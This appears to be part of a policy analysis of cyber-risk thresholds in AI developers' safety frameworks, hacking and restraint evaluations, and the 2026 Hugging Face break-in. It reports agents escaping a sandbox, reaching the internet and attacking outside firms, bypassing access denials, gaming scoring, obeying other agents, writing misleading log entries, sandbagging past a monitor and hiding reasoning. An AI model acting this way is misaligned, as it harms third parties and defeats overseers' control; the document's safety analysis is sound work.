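Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for hacking. It listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate further, while weapons and AI research had thresholds tied to set safeguards. In its newer company-wide risk reports, Anthropic can assess the danger of a model's hacking ability without a threshold. This avoids arguments over whether a model has technically crossed one, but it gives outsiders no fixed point at which to expect the company to act.

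### One model, two readings

OpenAI's definition of its Critical level is less precise than it seems. For example, a developer might give a new model twelve well-protected products to attack. After a month, the model has working zero-day exploits for three of them, a web browser, a phone operating system and the software of an industrial controller. An engineer chose the products, restarted the model twice after crashes, and once told it to abandon a dead end. The definition doesn't make clear whether this model has reached Critical.

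Whether the model meets the "many" part of the threshold depends on how systems are counted. The model broke into three of the twelve products, which is not many if each product is one system. If each device is a system, the model passes easily, because the browser and the phone software run on hundreds of millions of devices. A third approach is to treat the twelve products as a sample and infer that the model could break into about a quarter of all similar products, which would be a great many.

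OpenAI's ratings suggest that it doesn't require a long list of products. Its published account of Astra's expert-led tests describes one browser and one operating system. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that researchers used a later model, released to vetted customers in November 2026, to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. OpenAI may have further evidence that it hasn't published, but it seems most sensible to read the threshold as requiring a sample of a few difficult products, since nobody can test them all.

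To meet the threshold, a model must also attack "critical" systems. An industrial controller in a power station surely qualifies. A browser is a less clear case because it controls no machinery, but an attacker who takes over an engineer's browser may be able to reach the power station from there.

The meaning of "hardened" is harder to settle. The developer tested the latest version of each product with all its normal protections, but without a security team watching for intruders, whereas a bank's network has both the protections and the team. If "hardened" means well-built software, the imagined model passes, but if it means a defended organisation, the test provides almost no evidence. OpenAI's practice again suggests the easier standard. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, an Italian account of the model's system card, GPT-6 Cyber could not beat the fully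 hardened targets in one set of tests and solved none of the 15 hardest cases, yet OpenAI still rated it Critical. If the magazine's summary is accurate, a model can reach the threshold without defeating the strongest defences.

Under a strict reading of "without human intervention", the engineer's single restart keeps the model below the threshold. When OpenAI announced Astra's rating in September, however, it explained the threshold more plainly as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". The imagined model easily meets that description, since the engineer guided it only once in a month. The plainer version is also safer, because a criminal can restart a crashed program too, and a model that needs so little help is hardly less dangerous than one that needs none.

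The other route to Critical is also hard to apply. Suppose the developer tells the same model to obtain a company's payroll records, and it gets in by combining a stolen password with a known flaw in a way that no one has recorded before. The strategy is new in the everyday sense, but it may not meet OpenAI's standard, because OpenAI's examples of novel operations involve new zero-days or new methods of sending commands to captured machines, and this attack has neither. If the developer also supplied a map of the network, the model arguably had more than a "high level desired goal" to work from.

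The same results could put the model at Critical or leave it at High, where OpenAI could release it with safeguards and would not have to halt development. OpenAI settles such cases with what it calls "holistic judgment". Its automated tests have preset pass marks that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, but the framework does not list those marks.

Some of this vagueness is useful. A rule such as "exploits for six products out of twelve" would be clear, but developers could train for those twelve products, and the rule would become outdated as software improved. OpenAI says in its legal document that, as a precaution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did the same with Astra in August. This precaution works only if the people who judge the evidence admit their doubts.

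### How much harm counts as severe

The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the 50 deaths or $1 billion in OpenAI's legal document. Yet the two documents describe hacking ability in nearly identical terms, which suggests that OpenAI did not derive its thresholds precisely from either document's harm figures.

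The higher bar mainly affects safeguards, which OpenAI has to show "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A hacking model could meet this requirement and still enable a good deal of ordinary crime. If criminals used it to steal $100,000 from each of 100,000 small firms, the $10 billion total would fall far short of the bar in the Preparedness Framework. It would exceed the $1 billion line in the legal document only if OpenAI counted the whole campaign as a single incident. Espionage is even harder to measure against these thresholds, because a spy agency that copies a defence ministry's files kills nobody directly and causes no loss that is easy to price.

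OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety measures cover many smaller harms. This division is defensible, since a company that treats lesser threats such as phishing emails as potential catastrophes will soon stop taking its own warnings seriously. But it leaves the smaller harms to product policies that do not carry the same formal duties.

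Google DeepMind gives no figure for severe harm, so outsiders cannot check whether its threshold is higher or lower than OpenAI's. For some risks, including biological weapons, it has a lower "tracked" level for harm that would be significant but not severe. It has no such level for hacking, so its framework might not cover an attack that closed a region's hospitals for a week. The company says its other safety practices address risks outside the framework.

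### Criticism of the thresholds

Specialists disagreed about OpenAI's April 2025 framework revision, Fortune (2025) reported. Some praised the company for publishing an update that no law required. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, whereas the new version allows it to release a High or Critical model with sufficient safeguards.

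The two versions measure different things, so the change is not simply a loosening. The old version rated a model again after safeguards were added. A model that refused to write exploits would score well, even if a determined user could trick it into writing them. Version 2 rates the underlying ability first and then assesses separately whether the safeguards hold.

In his 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman welcomes that change but makes two more serious objections. One is that the cyber thresholds are too high. He calls the High threshold vague and points out that it requires "automating" attacks, although a model might greatly strengthen human hackers well before it could replace them. He adds that the Critical threshold sounds extremely high.

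Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High by removing bottlenecks, "including" by automation, so a model that removed them in another way could presumably count. But both of the framework's examples involve automation, and a company that wanted to avoid the label could cite them to argue that automation is required.

Events have partly supported the worry about Critical. OpenAI gave Astra that rating less than 17 months after publishing the threshold, so the level was reachable. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as only High, took part in the Hugging Face break-in. A model can evidently do real damage to outsiders before it reaches Critical, the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards throughout development. OpenAI could reply that the threshold worked as intended, because the damage was far below its definition of severe harm. But a break-in by its own agents led the company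 to rebuild its research systems, which makes that reply less convincing. High may have needed stricter requirements inside the laboratory, wherever OpenAI sets the threshold for Critical.

Stein-Perlman also objects that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that its safeguards work. He argues that OpenAI could promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from any dangerous model, because the whole dispute is about what is sufficient. Astra, for example, refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, so about one in twelve got past its refusals. Other safeguards may catch most of these, but a reader can't tell from the framework whether 91.5% is a pass, or whether 80% would have been.

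He is particularly doubtful about evidence that a model is aligned. OpenAI lists several kinds of argument that could support a safety claim, and accepts one or more of them as enough for each route to severe harm. Some of these arguments rely on how models behave in tests or have behaved in the past, but a model trying to deceive its developers could behave well in every test and cause a catastrophe on a rare later occasion.

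OpenAI has answered some of this, mostly without replying directly. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising risk. The framework requires staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. These levels may be demanding, but OpenAI does not publish them in the framework, so the objection still applies for anyone outside the company.

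Stein-Perlman also complained that OpenAI had no safety buffer, an allowance for abilities that its tests might miss. The company's 2026 legal document refers to "appropriate safety margins", and the company applied one to Astra in August. It has not said how large a margin should be.

A similar criticism applies to Google DeepMind, which must reduce risk to an "acceptable level". Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and writes that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". It is more specific than OpenAI about security, because Security level 2+ names the kinds of attackers it is meant to resist.

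### The rewriting of OpenAI's framework

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. But version 2 was still in force, with no standard for Critical safeguards, when OpenAI gave Astra that rating on September 1, 2026. Although OpenAI had not promised an update, the purpose of writing a framework early is to settle the hard questions before a valuable model depends on the answers.

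In its statement of August 18, OpenAI said that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Most of the current framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI plans to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to take more account of the environments in which models work. This would suit hacking agents better than a threshold based on skill alone.

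OpenAI has also begun to set a threshold by comparing models. It requires its new monitoring for training and tests that involve tools on any model "of Sol capability or higher", meaning at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff only have to compare one model with another, which avoids arguments over words like "hardened". The threshold also covers models that are only High. However, a model could be worse than Sol at most things but better at breaking into networks, and OpenAI has not explained whether general ability or hacking ability would decide if the monitoring applies.

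OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for version 2 by the end of November 2026. Early that month it still rated GPT-6 Cyber under the old scheme, as Critical for hacking, High for biological and chemical risks, and below High for AI self-improvement. The closest thing to a standard for Critical safeguards is therefore a passage in its September announcement about Astra. In it, OpenAI says safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing zero-day exploits for hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from end to end, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The passage gives no figure for "robustly" or "rapidly".

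## Testing an agent's hacking ability and its restraint

Before anyone can place a model above or below a threshold, testers have to find out what it can do. They do this with a capability test, giving the agent a target and permission to attack it. They also need to know whether the agent will overstep its task when it has the chance, so they run a propensity test, in which the agent gets a job with limits it could break.

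Testing an agent's restraint takes much more evidence than testing its hacking ability. One successful break-in shows that an agent can break in, even if it failed many times before. One violation shows that an agent sometimes oversteps, but a clean record can't show that it never will. Even thousands of runs may be too few to show that an agent is restrained, though a dozen may settle whether it is dangerous.

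### How OpenAI measured Astra's ability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the agent gets the faulty program, the repaired version and a short description of the flaw. A grader checks how far the agent progresses, from triggering the flaw to running its own code. The test uses V8 without the rest of the browser, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can escape a browser's sandbox.

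The scoring is also generous. Astra had five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earned full marks for that flaw. A model that succeeded in half its attempts would exploit a given flaw at least once about 97% of the time, and would have a better than one-in-four chance of scoring 100% on the whole test.

OpenAI also worried about contamination, which happens when a model has already seen the test material, or something close to it, in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different flaw in the same software and used that. A recalled flaw can help a real attacker only if the victim hasn't updated the software, so such a success is weak evidence of a threat to well-maintained systems.

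To get around this, OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). It also found the two zero-days mentioned earlier, which it could not have learned from public reports. These results are better evidence of skill than the perfect score, although 20 flaws in one piece of software is a narrow sample.

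Another test used 262 program files made from 19 privately developed programs, which should not have appeared in any training data. The agent had to work out what each program did without seeing its source code. Given four tries, Astra fully solved 99.2% of the files, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

OpenAI also tested both models on 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses, including programs that filter an agent's outgoing network traffic. Astra solved 10 of them and Sol solved one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these programs alone, because further barriers surround them. Even so, a model that can solve nearly half of these challenges could do much more damage if it went beyond what it was allowed to do.

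ExploitBench and its newer version give the agent a known bug. In the expert-led assessments mentioned earlier, Astra had to find flaws for itself in the browser and the operating system. OpenAI gave it the source code for both, along with standard research tools and a goal. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

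Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours. If the experts had not checked the browser, OpenAI would have claimed more than it had shown.

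These assessments are the most direct evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating, because Astra worked on real products with almost no human help. But two targets are too few to estimate how often Astra would succeed against a hardened product chosen at random.

The results of an outside test were less clear. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive hacking ability, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities Irregular observed did not extend to fully hardened targets.

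That seems to conflict with OpenAI's results. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's long runs with dozens of helpers may have got more out of the model. Chance could also play a part, since a model able to solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about one time in 17. An agent can also get much better at breaking in while hardly improving at staying hidden. In Irregular's tests, Astra's average success at avoiding detection was 52%, against 51% for Sol.

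### Attacks on whole networks

A real intrusion usually takes more than one exploit. The attacker has to explore the network, gain more access and move from machine to machine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges to test whether agents can do this. These are simulated networks that an agent tries to take over without human help.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, Mythos reportedly succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, a second-hand figure from Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

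The result depends partly on how long the testers let the agent work. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving when it reached the cap. Its failures therefore don't show that it would have failed with more tokens.

The attack was also easier because the agents started with access to the network, no one was defending it, and they were not penalized for setting off alarms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

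A failure can be just as easy to misread. At first, neither model completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI noted that Mythos had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could handle industrial equipment. By May it had reportedly completed that range too.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for its offices, system management and research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no attack route planted by its designers. The agent begins without a password and has to gain administrative control of the research network.

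In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At these prices, the cost would deter few attackers who had access to the unrestricted model.

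These results have substantial caveats. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the runs provide little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test inside and outside starting positions separately. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.

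The lack of a security team may matter more. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody to investigate an alarm or disconnect a computer. In a real company, staff might notice a 15-hour attack, and Irregular's results suggest that Astra is much weaker at hiding than at breaking in. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

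Haigh still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That seems reasonable, since many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy. AISI also expects the models can do more than it observed, because it did not try larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide.

### What agents do when they could overstep

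OpenAI designed its main test of restraint after the Hugging Face break-in. It used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark its agents had been working on at the time of the break-in. In ExploitGym, an agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI added a second flag to a service in the surrounding test system as a honeypot, or bait. An agent could get this flag by attacking that service, which was not its assigned target.

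At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had reported 56% for Sol two days before it published the 55.4% figure. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs and failed without cheating in the rest, which is what its developers wanted.

OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots resembling this test, although its training generally penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. The result is therefore some evidence that Astra's restraint extends beyond the situations it was trained on. OpenAI warns that the test used only two planted services and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

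Astra was less restrained in a more ordinary setting. When office software denied it access or displayed a warning, it looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the barrier should still have stopped the agent.

AISI's test of restraint produced a more worrying result. The test was whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people rely on. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra could not reach anything outside the simulation, and other AI models generated the responses of the network and tools.

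In the version described in the system card, Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%), even in some cases where it had recognised them as automated.

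On September 28, AISI announced that Astra did this more often in its simulations than earlier OpenAI models.

Astra showed more restraint than its predecessor in the honeypot test, but less than earlier OpenAI models in the supply-chain test. One likely reason is that attacking the honeypot means stealing the answer from the test system, which closely resembles the cheating that OpenAI penalises in training. An agent may instead see attacking outside software as a legitimate, if extreme, way to solve a hard problem.

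Unclear instructions also matter, since a clearer rule cut Astra's violations by a factor of about 30. But they can't fully explain the violations, because Astra left the honeypot alone even though it had no explicit prohibition either.

If a test counts completed attacks, the earlier models' lower rates may also partly reflect a lack of skill. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a weaker model may not devise one or may stop partway through. A reviewer should therefore be careful about calling the model with fewer violations more obedient.

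Astra seems to have learned to avoid one kind of overstepping without becoming reliable in general. Its operators should state the limits of each task explicitly, because this clearly helps. They should also enforce those limits with something other than the model's own judgment, because two runs in 500 still ended in an attack.

### What a small number of runs can show

Suppose an agent completes a cyber range in 3 of 10 runs. Its estimated success rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%, so ten runs are too few to tell whether the agent usually fails or usually succeeds. The table gives the same calculation for the results above.

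| Test and model | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (reported, May) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| Supply-chain test, GPT-6 Astra, internet not mentioned | 60 of 499 | 9% to 15% |
| Supply-chain test, GPT-6 Astra, internet ruled out | 2 of 500 | 0.05% to 1.4% |

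Mythos looks three times as good as GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, but two equally able models would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in six. The Zero Energy results are much more certain. Even at the low end of the interval, GPT-6 Astra would succeed in 72% of runs under those conditions, which is more than enough to count as dangerous.

It is much harder to show that an agent almost never does something. If an agent oversteps with probability *p* in each run, its chance of completing *n* runs without overstepping is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* clean runs, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. This upper bound is about 3% after 100 clean runs and 0.3% after 1,000.

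OpenAI reports its honeypot results as percentages, but the 1.3% solve rate at maximum effort requires at least 75 runs. If Astra made no attacks in exactly 75 runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as 4%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without an attack.

These rates matter because companies use agents thousands of times. If an agent does 10,000 similar tasks, a 4% violation rate means 400 violations. The 0.4% rate from the stricter supply-chain test would mean about 40, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 140. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a violation.

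At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, 30,000 runs on a range like Zero Energy would cost about $5 million. The 12 runs that showed the model's hacking ability cost roughly $2,000. A large developer could afford the bigger test, but it would be a serious expense for most outside evaluators.

Even with many runs, the 3/*n* rule can mislead, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use and that each run is independent. Thousands of runs against the same two honeypots would give good evidence about how an agent handles those two, but very little about how it handles a third kind of temptation. Both tests of restraint also used unusually hard tasks, so they may overestimate how often an agent oversteps in routine work.

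In a test closer to routine work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents. Astra redid the final step of each task with simulated tools, and a monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data or disabling monitoring without permission. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

Even at Astra's rate of 0.063%, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would get four or five serious flags a week. If its staff trusted Astra more than Sol and used it three times as much, the total number of flags would go up, despite the lower rate per task.

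### How test conditions bias the results

Testers often switch off safeguards to see what the model can do, as AISI did for Zero Energy and OpenAI did for the honeypot test. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary user could do with the public version, where refusals and classifiers would block much of the work. They also overstate how many of a model's violations would cause damage, since a monitor might stop some of them. But they are appropriate for judging what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what an agent could do inside a laboratory that had reduced its safeguards.

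Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability, such as giving it good tools and enough time. If testers do this badly, a dangerous model looks safe. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed both how capable agents appeared and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. Weak elicitation also makes a model look more restrained than it is, because an agent with an easy task has little reason to break the rules. OpenAI chose the hardest ExploitGym problems to avoid this.

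A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then told them to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The experiment shows that OpenAI would probably miss it if Astra chose to hide its abilities, as the company acknowledges. It does not show that Astra makes that choice, because OpenAI had to ask for the behaviour.

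Awareness of being tested is harder to correct for. A model that thinks it is being watched may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a test that finds no misbehaviour will usually overstate the model's restraint. Apollo Research, which ran separate tests for deception and sabotage, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness and the testing lasted only three days.

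OpenAI tried to allow for this in its replay of employee tasks. When it left out cases where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but this filter misses any suspicions a model doesn't put into words. In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote down much less of its reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote down none.

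Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's network might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that nobody could be harmed, the 12% rate would overstate the danger to real systems. AISI is running follow-up experiments to test this. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they exceeded their assigned limits. An agent that attacks only what it believes is fake could therefore still attack something real.

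## Risks of switching on hacking ability for tests and training

Switching off an agent's refusals makes a hacking test more accurate, but during the run the agent has the skill, and usually the tools, to break into computers and won't refuse to do so. The developer has then made three of the four decisions involved in giving an agent hacking powers. The only remaining restriction is on who can use the agent, which does very little to prevent harm the agent causes on its own.

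A developer that lowers a model's refusals for a test is deciding to give it offensive ability, even if nobody outside the company will ever use the model. In 2026, developers often seem to have treated this as a technical setting. OpenAI spent weeks assessing GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, but earlier that summer it had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark with safeguards off, and it later called this "routine testing".

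### The decisions behind the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI used the ExploitGym benchmark to find the upper limit of its models' ability. In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left out its production classifiers and reduced the models' refusals.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains why it switched the safeguards off, but its description of the test set-up does not name any person or committee that approved this. The report mentions the Safety Advisory Group at the end, as a reviewer of the repairs. Someone senior may have approved each run, but the word "routine" suggests a standing practice that needed no new approval when a stronger model took the same test. A release review would not have caught the problem either, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

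OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated", and staff had tested the sandbox before using it. Agents had no direct internet access but could still reach some internal services. OpenAI assumed that the agents could get no further.

That assumption had already failed in training. In May, without OpenAI's permission, agents began leaving one another messages on a message board and reached the internet. An internal team noticed late that month, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or understand its importance. On June 27, a security monitor raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity took down an internal service. The security team found signs of an administrator-level break-in,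 rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses it knew about. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In July, staff treated the break-in as a software fault, so they repaired the software and restarted the tests. If they had also treated it as evidence about the model, they would have had to ask whether the tests should continue with the same safeguards off.

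OpenAI also did not monitor the agents' reasoning during these evaluations, although it already had monitors that read models' reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents. According to The Next Web, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. That is a weak reason, since the purpose of the test was to find that out. Monitoring also need not spoil the measurement, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not change the score the way a refusal does. When OpenAI later gave Astra its honeypot tests, it ran the safeguards in an observation-only mode.

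Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and used exposed login details for accounts on several other services. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, then disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe.

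OpenAI discovered its role only after another alert, on July 19. Responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and in that time agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. By July 23, staff had reported that every model in the prototype's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version and shut that down too.

### What OpenAI, METR and Redwood concluded

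OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%. Sol was also available to customers with its safeguards on, so a model's approval for release is weak evidence of how it will behave in a test that removes those safeguards.

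The test's design made trouble more likely. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can, and the agents that worked longest were most likely to join in. Hard tasks, long runs and reduced refusals are each useful for testing maximum ability, but together they gave capable agents a strong reason to look outside the test and plenty of time to do so.

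OpenAI first believed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. METR and Redwood concluded that most wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. Many had already cheated to get the right answer, but they thought the scorer would check their method and disqualify them. OpenAI's version didn't check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed this motive.

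Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, but others went ahead. One dropped its objections when another agent posted a message telling it to proceed. OpenAI now trains models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' breach of Hugging Face to several habits that training had rewarded, including reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. The company also accepts that it failed to extend its product safeguards to internal tests. When it repeated the ExploitGym evaluation, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could reduce the agents' tendency to attack surrounding systems by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the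 security team more than a day before the breach.

The first of these findings suggests that OpenAI could have kept much of the protection without restoring the refusals. If ordinary instructions to stay within bounds leave a model's hacking score mostly intact, there was little reason to omit them. The second finding is less reassuring, because OpenAI made that judgment in hindsight, using a monitoring system it had expanded because of the incident. An alert also does not stop anything by itself, as was clear in June when staff let the run continue.

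METR and Redwood could not settle either point. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned fixes, so they did not examine how OpenAI came to run the test with so little protection. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for its experiments. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some editorial choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

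OpenAI says that no tampering affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR and Redwood also saw no successful edits to the original records, but in about 7% of the transcripts agents had deliberately produced misleading entries in the first place, which is a problem for anyone who relies on monitoring. The misleading entries were small experiments that a reader could easily spot, but a more careful agent might leave an unedited record of something that never happened.

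### Other agents that reached real systems

Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these test runs to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, which suggests a different failure from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents defeated barriers that staff had set up and tested, whereas a misconfigured test may never have had the intended barriers. Better sandboxes would help against failures like OpenAI's, but catching a misconfiguration requires someone to check the set-up before the agents start, which takes much less work.

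Meta has disclosed similar incidents during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) includes Google among the companies whose models have carried out unauthorised hacks.

CyberScoop calls such escapes "seemingly routine" and links to a report that OpenAI's models accessed Australian government systems. Whether that case counts as a failure of testing depends on what the models were being used for. If they were taking a hacking test, OpenAI had probably made them less likely to refuse, as it did in July. If employees were using them for ordinary work, the refusals may have been fully in place, and the mistake would be that OpenAI gave its internal agents too much access.

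The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of these cases were probably much milder than the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe, though its review was still under way. Even so, with this many organisations notified, it is hard to see the July agents' behaviour as a one-off caused by a badly designed benchmark.

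In both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the developers meant to keep the agents inside a closed test, and outsiders suffered the consequences when that failed.

### Conditions for running a hacking test

OpenAI changed its research rules after July. Its new conditions together make a reasonable checklist for any developer that plans to make a model refuse less often.

1. Isolate the agent on the assumption that one barrier will fail. OpenAI now wants its research systems to withstand the loss of any single task or supporting service without giving an agent access to the internet or other internal networks. In July, the sandbox had passed its own tests, so a successful test of one barrier is not enough.

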